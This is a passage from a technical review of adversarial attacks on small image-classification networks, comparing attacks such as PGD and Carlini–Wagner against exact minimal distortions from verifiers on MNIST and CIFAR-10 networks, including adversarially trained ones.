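| $m(x)$ | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

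At 0.4 the margin falls by 2 for each unit to the right, so gradient descent moves right and stops at 0.9. The attack distance is 0.5, which overestimates the minimal distance by 67%. To reach 0.1, the attack would have to move left, where the margin rises from 1.0 to 1.2 at 0.3 before it falls. Taking smaller steps or more of them doesn't help, because gradient descent still moves right from every point between 0.3 and 0.4.

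The distance penalty in the Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't help either. The attack minimises the distance plus $c$ times the margin. Starting from 0.4, it moves to 0.9 if $c$ is above 0.5 and stays at 0.4 if $c$ is smaller. The point 0.1 has a lower total than 0.9, but descent from 0.4 never reaches it.

### Why random starts may not help

With ε = 0.35, PGD's random starting point can lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75, and only the inputs from 0.05 to 0.1 are adversarial. PGD moves left and succeeds if it starts below 0.3, but if it starts above 0.3 it moves right and ends at 0.75, where the margin is still 0.3. The successful starts cover 0.25 of an interval 0.7 long, or 36%. With ten independent starts, the chance that all fail is $(0.45/0.7)^{10}$, or about 1.2%.

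Tjeng and colleagues explain PGD's failures in the same way. PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, which is the set of starting points from which the attack reaches that example. The success rate of a single random start is therefore the share of the allowed region that these basins cover. In the one-input example, the adversarial inputs themselves make up 7% of the allowed interval, so PGD from a random start is five times as likely to succeed as a random guess.

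An image has hundreds of inputs, and the basins can cover a far smaller share of the allowed region. If ten pixels each had to start in a particular 36% of their range, a random start would succeed about once in 30,000 tries, and ten restarts would almost certainly all fail.

Carlini and colleagues examined cases where the exact minimal distortion was far smaller than the distortion the attack found. Gradient descent converged to the exact solution when they first took a small step towards it from the original image. Taking a random first step instead did not significantly improve the attack's result.

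The number of pixels probably explains the difference. In 784 dimensions, a random step typically has only about 1/28 ($1/\sqrt{784}$) of its length along any given direction, and it is as likely to point away from the exact solution as towards it. The helpful step can be used to diagnose the failure but not to fix it, because an attacker would need to know the exact solution to take it.

PGD can miss adversarial examples even with thousands of restarts. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) reports attacks on 500 test images for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. Within an L2 distance of 2.0, PGD left 81.2% of the images correctly classified with one start and 53.6% with 10,000 starts. An attack that searches the network's linear regions left only 3.2%, so PGD with 10,000 starts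 missed adversarial examples for about half of the images.

Starting near the original image also helps explain why large errors cluster by image. Carlini and colleagues report that, for an image of a 9 on their adversarially trained network, the exact L∞ distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's, depending on the target class, which means the attack overestimated them by 27% to 89%. In the most extreme cases they examined, gradient descent initially moved away from the exact solution for most targets.

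They don't explain why so many targets share the problem. The nine attacks on an image may share part of their gradient. At the start, the Carlini–Wagner penalty is the logit of the original class minus the logit of the target. Only the second term differs between targets, so if the gradient of the first term dominates and points in the wrong direction, all nine attacks start in the wrong direction.

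### Gradients that round to zero

Lee and Chandrakasan identify three further reasons for an attack to fail on a network that isn't robust, and propose a correction for each. The first concerns the loss that PGD normally tries to increase, the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the loss and its slope are

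$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The slope of the loss is −0.27 at a margin of 1 and about −0.000000002 at a margin of 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss rounds to exactly zero once the margin exceeds about 17. A tiny gradient doesn't harm L∞ PGD as long as its signs are right. But rounding can turn the signs into noise, or set the whole gradient to zero, in which case the attack doesn't move.

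Large weights alone can cause this. Multiplying the margin in the one-input example by 100 leaves the decision boundary at 0.1 and 0.9 and the exact minimum at 0.3. But the margin at 0.4 is now 100, and PGD may not move at all.

The same fault made defensive distillation look robust, but Lee and Chandrakasan also found it in ordinary networks. Their correction replaces the true class in the loss with the second most likely class and moves the image towards that class. The network gives this class a low probability, so the loss is large and its gradient is usable. They apply the correction only to images on which the ordinary attack has failed. The ordinary attack alone gets as many random starts as the ordinary and corrected attacks combined.

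On one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, trained without a penalty on large weights, ordinary PGD left 6.26% of the test images correctly classified at a budget of 4/255. With the correction, the figure fell to 0.10%. On a network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, it fell from 7.94% to 4.10%. Nobody has computed exact values for these networks, but the corrected attack found adversarial examples that ordinary PGD had missed.

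### Gradients that ignore nearby ReLUs

In the one-input example, ReLU(0.3 − x) is off at x = 0.4 and contributes nothing to the gradient, although it turns on only 0.1 away. The gradient is exact for the current linear region but carries no information about the next one. Lee and Chandrakasan moved CIFAR-10 images by a single FGSM step of 8/255 and counted how many units changed state. On one network, 7.7% of the ReLUs switched on or off. Max-pooling units pass on the largest of several values, and in 20.6% of them a different value became the largest.

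For their second correction they run the network as usual but compute the gradient as if each ReLU were a softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$. This is a smooth curve whose slope, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, is positive even where the ReLU is off. At 0.4, the softplus slopes are 0.599 for ReLU(x) and 0.475 for ReLU(0.3 − x), so the estimated slope of the margin is

$$-2(0.599) + 8(0.475) \approx +2.6$$

instead of −2. The attack now moves left, crosses the peak at 0.3 and arrives at 0.1, the exact minimum.

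Softplus can also send the attack in the wrong direction. If we change the 8 in the margin to a 4, the margin never reaches zero on the left, and the nearest adversarial example is at 0.9. The softplus slope at 0.4 is still positive, about +0.7, so the attack moves left and gets stuck at 0 with a margin of 0.6, whereas ordinary descent would have succeeded. So it makes sense to keep the ordinary attack and use softplus only where the ordinary attack fails, as Lee and Chandrakasan do.

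On their eight networks for CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this correction alone changed PGD's result by less than half a percentage point. It had a larger effect on FGSM, lowering accuracy by ten points on one network. FGSM's single large step changes the state of more ReLUs than each of PGD's small steps, so the gradient at the starting point is less reliable.

### Too few steps

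The third cause Lee and Chandrakasan identify is stopping the attack too early. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on large weights that grew during training, and attacked it within an L2 distance of 0.5. After five PGD steps, the network still classified 7.11% of the images correctly, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1%, so a five-step attack alone would have wrongly suggested that the penalty made the network more robust.

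A better starting point can replace some of an attack's steps. Lee and Chandrakasan used two gradient computations to estimate the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, started PGD in that direction, and used the remaining three for ordinary steps. This lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and another way of estimating a good direction lowered it to 3.60%.

Steps that are too small can have the same effect as too few, as probably happened to BIM in Marro and Lombardi's experiments.

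### How much the corrections recover

Lee and Chandrakasan compared their corrected PGD with results from Tjeng and colleagues' verifier on four networks with certified training. The table shows how far each attack overstates the accuracy that remains within the budget, in percentage points. The ranges allow for images on which the verifier timed out.

| Network | Data and budget | Ordinary PGD | Corrected PGD |
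|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | MNIST, 0.4 | 2.56 | 1.69 |
| Large convolutional | MNIST, 0.3 | 3.08–3.15 | 1.47–1.54 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1.60–1.96 | 1.02–1.38 |
| Residual | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.78–1.09 | 0.15–0.46 |

The corrections removed about a third of the error on the two small networks, half on the large one and at least 58% on the residual one. Most of the gain on MNIST came from correcting for ReLUs and pooling units that switch, and most of the gain on CIFAR-10 from correcting for a loss near zero.

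Lee and Chandrakasan conclude that there may be other causes, or better corrections for the three they found. Local maxima are an obvious candidate, because none of the corrections guarantees that an attack starts in the right basin. The attacks were also fairly short, with 50 gradient computations in total on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so longer ones might have done better.

Longer attacks can also miss adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an MNIST image of an 8 that a small convolutional network still classifies as an 8 after PGD with 200 steps and 10 random starts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found an image within the same ε that the network classifies as a 2. The search probably used a MILP solver, since Gowal and colleagues use Tjeng and colleagues' MILP formulation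 for their other exact results.

They chose this image as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Across the whole test set at ε = 0.3, the same PGD settings missed at most 6% of the attackable images on a network with an existing form of certified training, and at most 30% on a network trained with their own method, which minimises a worst-case loss computed by interval arithmetic. Both figures are upper limits because they count every image the verifier timed out on as attackable. Unless time-outs explain the difference, the same attack can miss a much larger share of attackable images on one network than on another.

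### Searching one linear region at a time

Croce and colleagues' attack does not follow the gradient of a loss at all. Within one linear region, finding the nearest misclassified point is a convex problem, which has no false local minima. There are too many regions to search them all, so the attack samples them:

1. It takes the nearest training image from another class and searches along the line to the original image for a point close to the decision boundary.
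2. It picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far and determines which linear region contains it. Four in five of these points lie on the side facing the original image.
3. It computes the nearest misclassified point in that region and keeps it if it is closer than the previous best.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 500 regions, then starts again with an image from a different class.

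The decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so a closer point on it is likely to be nearby. The attack also saves time by abandoning a region once a lower bound shows that the region contains no closer point, much as a MILP solver drops a branch.

This attack can also miss the minimum. In the one-input example, a training image on the left leads it straight to 0.1. But the sampling distance never exceeds the current attack distance, so if the attack starts from 0.9, it samples points at most 0.5 away and never reaches the region below 0.3.

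An earlier version, limited to small fully connected networks, found L2 distances up to 9% shorter than those from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, so the true minimum in those cases is at least that far below the two attacks' results. The newer version runs on networks with more than 2.8 million neurons. The next table shows its results on three MNIST networks, as the percentage of 500 test images still correctly classified within an L2 distance of 1.5. PGD used 10,000 random starts and Carlini–Wagner 10,000 iterations.

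| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6 | 8.8 | 19.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 74.8 | 77.4 | 93.2 | 25.8 |

On the first two networks, the region search did about as well as the best other attack. On the third, it showed that most of the apparent L2 robustness did not exist. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly better on average. Across all the main tests, the region search was at most 5 percentage points behind the best attack, while every other attack was more than 50 points behind at least once.

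The region search is reliable but slow. On one graphics card, it took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini–Wagner with 100,000 iterations took 55 hours, and DeepFool took less than a minute. Croce and colleagues compared attacks only with each other, so their results give a lower bound on how far the older attacks were from the exact minimum, but don't show how close the region search came to it.

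### Borrowing branches from verifiers

Branch and bound is a more systematic way to escape a local minimum. If we split the one-input example into two cases, with ReLU(0.3 − x) on in the first and off in the second, gradient descent finds the nearest adversarial example in each, at 0.1 and 0.9. Because an attack doesn't require a proof, it can split only a few ReLUs and search the resulting cases.

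A complete verifier with a time limit is already an attack of this kind, because any adversarial example it finds before time runs out is valid. How well it works depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier with three solvers on their small convolutional MNIST network with certified training, at ε = 0.1:

| Method | Adversarial error found | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% (exact) | 3.5 |
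| Cbc | 4.30% | 18.9 |
| GLPK | 3.50% | 35.8 |
| PGD | 4.11% | – |

Cbc, a free solver, still found more adversarial examples than PGD. GLPK, also free, timed out on almost 4% of the images and found fewer than PGD. Branching therefore improves on gradient descent only if the solver gets through enough of the cases before the time limit.

### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that uses only gradients. Their main evidence is that PGD reaches local maxima with similar losses from different random starts. Carlini and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack came within about 12% of the minimum, and they regard this as support for the hypothesis.

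But local maxima with the same loss can lead to adversarial examples at very different distances. In the one-input example, PGD with a budget of 0.2 ends at either 0.2 or 0.6. The margin is 0.6 at both points, so the loss is the same. The decision boundary is 0.1 beyond the budget on the left and 0.3 beyond it on the right, which puts the nearest adversarial examples at distances of 0.3 and 0.5. An attack that finds only the one on the right overestimates the minimal distortion by 67%.

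The loss doesn't fully determine the class either. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes. The loss is 0.92 and the network is right. If the probabilities are 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one other class, the loss is only 0.80, but the network is wrong. An attack that maximises the loss can return the first result instead of the second.

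Other gradient attacks find adversarial examples that PGD misses. On a CIFAR-10 network that Croce and colleagues trained adversarially for L2, PGD with 10,000 starts left 30.2% of the images correctly classified within a distance of 1.25. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses only gradients, left 11.4%. Lee and Chandrakasan's corrected PGD, also a first-order attack, beat ordinary PGD on all four networks with verified results.

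The claim is therefore false if it means that no gradient attack can beat PGD as researchers usually run it. A weaker version may still hold, in which PGD usually finds a perturbation whose loss is close to the maximum within the budget. That would be enough for adversarial training, which needs high-loss perturbations rather than the closest adversarial example.

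## Does adversarial training change the overestimate?

Exact distances show whether adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the image, makes attacks less accurate, or both. On one small MNIST network, adversarial training raised the average exact L∞ distance about fourfold but barely changed the Carlini–Wagner attack's overestimate. In UG100, the attack pool's overestimate rose on all six architectures, but only by one to four percentage points.

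### The exact minimum

Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of their small network with Mądry and colleagues' method and repeated all 90 targeted searches. Reluplex finished 81 of the L∞ searches on the adversarially trained copy, compared with 38 on the original. It finished 35 cases on both networks:

| Network | Average attack distance | Average exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
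| Normally trained | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

The average exact distance rose by a factor of 4.2. The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but the new average is 423% of the old one, which is an increase of 323%.

Rounding errors aside, Reluplex proved in each of the 35 cases that the adversarially trained network has no adversarial example of the target class more than 0.001 closer than the one Reluplex found. Future attacks therefore can't undo the gain from adversarial training in these cases, whereas better attacks did undo the gain from defensive distillation. But the proof covers only one pair of networks, and the 35 cases are combinations of image and target drawn from at most ten images.

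Those 35 cases are also unusual, because Reluplex finished on the normally trained network mainly where an adversarial example was close by. Across all 90 cases, the average exact distance still rose by a factor of at least 2.8. On the normally trained network, the nearest known adversarial examples are 0.061 away on average, so the exact average can't be higher than that. On the adversarially trained network, the 81 finished cases average 0.193, so the average over all 90 would be about 0.173 even if the other nine distances were zero.

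The gain was uneven, and in 7 of the 35 cases the exact distance fell, by 12.8% on average. If those seven started at a typical distance of 0.039, each lost about 0.005, which is five times the precision of the search. The distances in the other 28 must then have risen about fivefold. A fall for one target class doesn't necessarily make the image easier to misclassify, since another class may have been closer all along. Carlini and colleagues take the seven cases as a reason to test defences on many more images.

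In a later study with newer verifiers, Bosman and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST using PGD with a budget of 0.3. They also found that the minimum, or critical ε, rose in almost all cases. The whole distribution moved up, including the images that were already the most robust. The minimum could still have fallen for some images, because a distribution doesn't show which image has which value.

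Their results for convolutional MNIST networks are less clear. Robustness improved significantly on a network trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3, but not on the same architecture trained at 0.1. But on the network trained at 0.1, the largest distance proved safe and the smallest distance known to be unsafe were 0.053 apart on average, so the verifier could have missed a real improvement.

Results differ on whether adversarial training makes verification easier. Bosman and colleagues report 59 times as many time-outs on one MNIST network after PGD training. In UG100, the solver proved more distances minimal after adversarial training on five of the six architectures. On the sixth, it proved all of them minimal with either training method. Carlini and colleagues suspected that their adversarially trained network made less use of its ReLUs' non-linearity. They counted how many ReLUs switched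 on or off between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between that network and the normally trained one.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Across the 35 shared cases, the search shortened the attack's distance by 12.3% on the normally trained network and 11.2% on the adversarially trained one, which correspond to average overestimates of at least 14.0% and 12.6%. The search's limited precision of 0.001 can't explain the lack of an increase after adversarial training. That precision is about 2.4% of the average attack distance on the normally trained network and 0.6% on the adversarially trained one, so a more precise search would probably raise the normally trained network's figure by more.

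Because the overestimate barely changed, the gain in robustness could have been estimated almost correctly from the attack alone. The average distance found by the attack rose by a factor of 4.3, and the exact average rose by a factor of 4.2.

The attack was also about equally accurate on cases further from the boundary. Removing the 35 shared cases from the 81 finished ones leaves 46, with an average exact distance of about 0.21 instead of 0.165. Their average improvement is 12.0%.

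Carlini and colleagues conclude that a network trained on an iterative attack doesn't just learn to resist that attack. Their exact distances rule out the worst form of such overfitting, in which the decision boundary stays where it was. But they trained with PGD and measured the overestimate of a different attack, so PGD's own overestimate may have grown without the experiment detecting it.

There is no exact comparison in L1 because only six searches finished on the normally trained network. Over all 90 cases, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest known adversarial example by only about 8.5%, from 7.49 to 8.13. The training used examples that limited the largest change to any pixel, so it may have done little against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

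For the 64 L1 searches that finished on the adversarially trained network, the average improvement over the attack was 6.3%, but the average distance fell by only about 1%, from 6.44 to 6.36. The attack's largest percentage errors must therefore be in cases with short distances.

### The UG100 attack pool

Marro and Lombardi trained each UG100 architecture with and without PGD adversarial training. The PGD training used 200 steps per attack and budgets of 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the pool of seven attacks with strong settings. The last two columns give the share of images on which the pool came within one grey level (1/255) of the exact distance.

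| Architecture | Overestimate, ordinary training | Overestimate, adversarial training | Within one grey level, ordinary | Within one grey level, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.5% | 2.5% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| MNIST B | 3.4% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 75.1% |
| MNIST C | 4.5% | 8.8% | 96.9% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.6% | 4.4% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 97.1% |

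After adversarial training, the overestimate grew on all six architectures, to between 1.3 and 2.7 times its previous value. It also grew on all six with the faster balanced settings. If adversarial training had no effect and the six results were independent, the chance of all six rising would be 1 in 64. The results are not fully independent, because the architectures for each dataset share the same test images, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

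Excluded images can't explain why the overestimate rose from 2.1% to 3.1% after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 C, because the solver settled every case under both kinds of training. On MNIST C, the share of settled cases rose from 86% to 97%, and the added cases may also be harder for attacks. But they would need an average overestimate of roughly 40% to account for the whole increase there.

A larger overestimate after adversarial training exaggerates the benefit of the training, but here only slightly. On MNIST C, the attack distance is 1.045 times the exact distance before training and 1.088 times after it. Comparing the two networks by attack distance therefore overstates the ratio of their average robustness by about 4%. On the other architectures, the error is between 1% and 3%.

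### Why fewer images are within one grey level

The fall in the last two columns looks much worse than the rise in the overestimate, partly because the distances are longer after training. If the exact distance to an adversarial example is 0.05 and the attack overestimates it by 4.5%, the gap is 0.00225, a little over half a grey level. If training doubles the distance and the percentage overestimate stays the same, the gap becomes 0.0045, more than one grey level.

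Marro and Lombardi don't tabulate average exact distances, so we can't calculate this part directly. Their third training method, which adds a penalty and pruning to adversarial training, allows a rough estimate on MNIST C. With that method, the overestimate is 4.8%, almost the same as the 4.5% with ordinary training, but only 68.2% of images are within one grey level. Longer distances probably explain most of that 29-point drop.

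Ordinary adversarial training lowers the share by 48 points. The two methods plausibly lengthen the distances by similar amounts, because they use the same budget. If so, about 29 of those points come from longer distances and 19 from less accurate attacks. On the other two MNIST architectures, the percentage overestimate rose by only about one point, so longer distances probably account for most of the fall there too.

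### Why the studies disagree

The 2017 study has too few cases to detect a change as small as the one in UG100. Some of its individual improvements were 30% or 40%, so a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points is plausible. With 35 independent cases per network, the difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of about 3 points. The true uncertainty is larger because errors cluster by image.

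On the adversarially trained network, the exact distances for the image of a 9 were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. If Reluplex finished all nine targets for that image, the average improvement would be at most 10.1% without it, instead of 11.6%. That one image would then have raised the average by at least 1.5 points, more than the difference between the two networks.

The studies also tested different attacks. The pool uses the best of seven attacks and can reach any wrong class, so its overestimate is small, and an extra two percentage points can double it. The same two points would be hard to notice in a single targeted attack's 14% overestimate. But if the Carlini–Wagner attack's overestimate had doubled, the increase would probably have shown up even in 35 cases.

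The Carlini–Wagner attack's accuracy seems fairly stable across the networks in UG100. Marro and Lombardi report that it overestimates the minimal distortion on MNIST by 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the nine networks. With three networks per training method, that standard deviation means the average overestimates for ordinary and adversarial training can differ by at most about 7 points. The attack may be somewhat less accurate on adversarially trained networks, but its average overestimate can't be twice as large as on ordinarily trained ones.

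Differences in training budget don't seem to explain the disagreement. Carlini and colleagues don't state their 2017 budget, but Bosman and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST when they followed Mądry and colleagues' procedure. If the 2017 budget was similar, it was about six times the 0.05 used in UG100. A larger budget should have made any harm to the attack easier to see, unless the effect shrinks with stronger training.

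The number of ReLUs that switch may also explain the difference, since gradients become less reliable as more ReLUs switch. On the 2017 network, this number didn't change significantly even though the boundary moved much further away, which fits the unchanged overestimate. If more ReLUs switch on UG100's adversarially trained networks, that would explain why attacks became less accurate there. Nobody seems to have published this count for UG100, but anyone could compute it from the released networks and adversarial examples.

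Tjeng and colleagues counted PGD's misses at fixed budgets, but without exact results for normally trained versions of the same networks, we can't tell whether the training made PGD worse.

### Adversarial training with more stable ReLUs

UG100's third training method uses the same PGD attack and budgets as the adversarial training above, and adds Xiao and colleagues' measures for reducing the number of unstable ReLUs. The last two columns of the table show the results for adversarial training alone and then for this third method.

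| Architecture | Overestimate | Distances proved minimal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 2.1% | 99.6% → 82.5% | 94.2% → 93.6% |
| MNIST B | 4.8% | 85.7% → 75.6% | 84.5% → 83.7% |
| MNIST C | 4.8% | 97.3% → 95.6% | 87.4% → 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 0.3% | 82.5% → 92.7% | 50.8% → 32.9% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.4% | 58.9% → 81.7% | 51.4% → 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.4% | 100% → 100% | 45.2% → 32.3% |

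The overestimate is lower than with adversarial training alone on every architecture except MNIST B. Compared with ordinary training, it is higher on four architectures and lower on two. The pool came closest to the minimum on CIFAR-10 A, where its overestimate was only 0.3%. A network with few unstable ReLUs is nearly linear around each image, so its gradient is a much better guide to the nearest adversarial example. But the method also cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 to 18 percentage points, to about a third, which is too low for a useful defence.

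On MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than two points. The solver proved fewer distances minimal with it than without it on all three architectures, and on MNIST A it left out 17.5% of the images. If those images are also hard for attacks, the 2.1% overestimate there is too low.

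## What do small networks tell us about large ones?

On small networks, a good pool of attacks comes within a few per cent of the exact minimal distortion. We can't assume the same for large networks, because the exact distances come only from networks with at most 1,800 ReLUs and from cases that a solver could finish. For larger networks, the evidence comes instead from newer verifiers, which can determine for most images whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distortion budget. This limits how many adversarial examples attacks could have missed.

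### Which networks the evidence covers

| Study | Data | ReLUs per network | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | MNIST | 20 and 40 | Minimal distance |
| Carlini and colleagues | MNIST | 72 | Minimal distance |
| Marro and Lombardi | MNIST | 100 to 288 | Minimal distance |
| Marro and Lombardi | CIFAR-10 | 464 to 1,800 | Minimal distance |
| Tjeng and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 400 to 107,496 | Whether an adversarial example exists within a budget |

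The networks in UG100, Marro and Lombardi's dataset, have about 1,900 to 79,500 parameters, and those for CIFAR-10 classify only 32% to 56% of the test images correctly. A network that is wrong about half the time probably has decision boundaries close to many images, which makes precise attacks easier. Attacks may be less precise on a more accurate CIFAR-10 network.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested has 60 times as many ReLUs as the largest in UG100. But certified training made that network easier to verify, and they tested it at only one budget, 8/255. They measured the share of images the attack missed, not a distance, and one network at one budget can't show how that share changes with network size.

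### Cases the solver did not finish

In both Carlini and colleagues' comparison and UG100, the solver did not prove a minimum in some cases. In UG100, the share of cases solved ranged from 56% on CIFAR-10 B with ordinary training to 100% on all three CIFAR-10 C networks.

The effect on the average depends on how many cases are missing and how much they differ from the rest. If a share $u$ of the cases is missing, and their overestimate is $k$ times that of the solved cases, then

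$$\text{overall average} = \text{solved average} \times \big(1 + u(k-1)\big)$$

The table shows the results of this formula for $k = 2$ and $k = 5$. The UG100 values are averages of the results for each network.

| Comparison | Cases missing | Overestimate, solved cases | If missing cases are twice as bad | If five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ordinary training | 58% | 13% | 21% | 44% |
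| Carlini–Wagner, adversarial training | 10% | 13% | 14% | 18% |
| Attack pool, UG100 MNIST | 12% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Attack pool, UG100 CIFAR-10 | 16% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The UG100 averages are not very sensitive to the missing cases. Even if the pool's overestimate were five times as large on those cases, it would still overestimate the minimal distortion by less than 6% on MNIST and less than 4% on CIFAR-10 overall. The 2017 comparison is much more sensitive. The two networks have the same overestimate on the solved cases, but if the overestimate were five times as large on the missing cases, the normally trained network's overall overestimate would be more than twice the other's.

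The calculation weights all images equally. If the UG100 overestimate is a ratio of average distances, as it appears to be, images with longer distances count for more. If the missing MNIST cases also had exact distances twice as long as the solved ones, the five-fold assumption would give about 7% instead of 5.9%.

The missing cases, where the solver ran out of time, probably have larger gaps between the attack distance and the true minimum. Marro and Lombardi based the solver's search range on the attack distance. If the attack had stopped far from the minimum, the solver had a larger region to search, with more unstable ReLUs, and was more likely to run out of time. The size of this effect is unknown.

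Researchers also select whole networks by whether a solver can handle them. This could bias the results in either direction, because a network that is easy to verify isn't always easy to attack precisely. On CIFAR-10 B, adding ReLU-stabilising measures to adversarial training helped both the solver and the attacks. But on MNIST C, adversarial training helped the solver while the pool's overestimate nearly doubled.

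### Does the overestimate grow with network size?

In UG100, how the pool's overestimate relates to network size depends on how we measure size. Among the three MNIST architectures, the overestimate is smallest on MNIST A under all three training methods. MNIST A has by far the most parameters, but only 100 ReLUs, compared with 256 for MNIST B and 288 for MNIST C. Most of its parameters are weights that connect 784 pixels to a single hidden layer.

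The order is reversed when the networks are ranked by number of ReLUs. With ordinary training, the overestimate then rises from 1.5% to 3.4% to 4.5% from the fewest ReLUs to the most. This is plausible, since the gradient can point the attack in the wrong direction whenever a ReLU switches, and more ReLUs that can switch make this more likely.

The CIFAR-10 networks don't follow the same pattern. With normal training, the overestimate is 2.1% at 464 ReLUs, 1.4% at 980 and 1.6% at 1,800. As the number of ReLUs grows, the overestimate rises with adversarial training and falls with the added stability measures. A straight line through the normally trained MNIST A and C networks would give about 29% at 1,800 ReLUs, roughly 18 times the 1.6% measured on CIFAR-10.

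We can't separate the possible causes using these six architectures. MNIST A is fully connected, while B and C are convolutional, so the difference between A and the other two may come from the type of layer. Five of the six have a single hidden layer, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of depth. Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of network size either, because image size, accuracy and typical distance also differ.

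Chance is also a plausible explanation, since three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order one time in six. The three training methods aren't independent tests, because they share architectures and test images. Even a clear trend between 100 and 1,800 ReLUs would be weak evidence about networks with millions.

### Do results for defences carry over?

Carlini and colleagues proposed testing defences meant for large networks on small ones. A verifier can't handle the large network, but it can compute exact distances on a small network with the same defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that doesn't work on a large dataset probably won't work on a small one either, and that a verifier can prove the failure on the small one.

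A defence that fails on a small network may still work on a large one. Adversarial training, for example, needs a network with enough capacity, so a failure with 72 hidden neurons might only mean that the network was too small. But if exact distances show that a defence only obstructed the attack, it may well do the same on a large network.

Success on a small network makes success on a large one more likely, but how much more depends on what proportion of defences work. Suppose that 70 of 90 proposed defences fail on large networks, the same proportion as the seven of nine that Athalye and colleagues broke. Suppose also that 90% of those 70 fail on a small network, and that the 20 sound defences all pass. The small-network test then eliminates 63 bad defences. Of the 27 defences that pass, 7 (26%) fail on large networks.

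The test is therefore a good filter, but a method that passes it may still fail on larger networks. Carlini and colleagues say that the fourfold gain from adversarial training on their small network doesn't guarantee that the method works at larger scale.

The size of an attack's overestimate is harder to generalise to large networks than a conclusion about whether a defence works, because it depends on the attack's settings as well as the network. Defences that mask the gradients, as defensive distillation did, can make the overestimate almost any size. UG100 contains no defences designed to mask gradients, so its average overestimates of 4% and 2% shouldn't be applied to a large network with an untested defence.

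### Adversarial examples hidden on purpose

Networks can also have adversarial examples that strong attacks almost never find. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have such examples in order to test whether verifiers give false proofs. A verifier has a bug if it certifies an image as robust when the researchers have planted an adversarial example nearby.

They used random synthetic data with two classes and between 10 and 75 input values. For each network they generated 20 inputs and chose an adversarial example for ten of them. In each planted example, every input value differs from the original by at least 98% of the budget, which was 0.2 or 0.5. The training then had two aims:

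- The network should misclassify the planted examples, but only by a small margin. A large margin made the examples easier for attacks to find.
- It should classify everything else within the budget correctly. Zhou and colleagues used adversarial training for this, with up to 150 PGD restarts and perturbations kept from the latest 300 rounds of training.

The experiment involved training 26 networks with 260 planted examples. To count as hidden, an example had to survive both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Of the 260 examples, 206 survived both.

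The hidden examples lie in very thin regions. On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues used PGD to estimate the distance from each planted example to the nearest correctly classified point. The average L∞ distance was 0.00026 on one network and 0.00073 on the other, or about 0.05% and 0.4% of the budget. An attack can pass very close to such a region without any sign of it in the gradient.

These results show that an attack can miss every adversarial example within a budget, but they don't show that it greatly overestimates the minimal distortion. The planted examples are almost at the edge of the budget, and the training did nothing to remove adversarial examples just outside it. With a budget of 0.5, the planted example might be at a distance of 0.495 and the nearest one the attack can find at 0.51. The attack would find nothing within the budget, but its estimate of the minimal distortion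 would be only 3% too high.

It is also unclear how often such regions arise by accident. Zhou and colleagues needed stored perturbations to help training converge, because its two aims conflict. This suggests ordinary training rarely produces such regions. However, adversarial training removes the examples that its own attack finds and leaves the ones it misses, which is half of what Zhou and colleagues' method does.

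A network probably needs spare capacity to contain adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. One of the fully connected networks in SoundnessBench has about 2.1 million weights and was trained on 20 inputs of ten numbers each. UG100's MNIST B, by contrast, has only 2,674 parameters to classify thousands of different digits. Small networks like this may have little room for isolated regions of misclassified inputs. If so, experiments on them would understate how much gradient attacks miss on larger ones.

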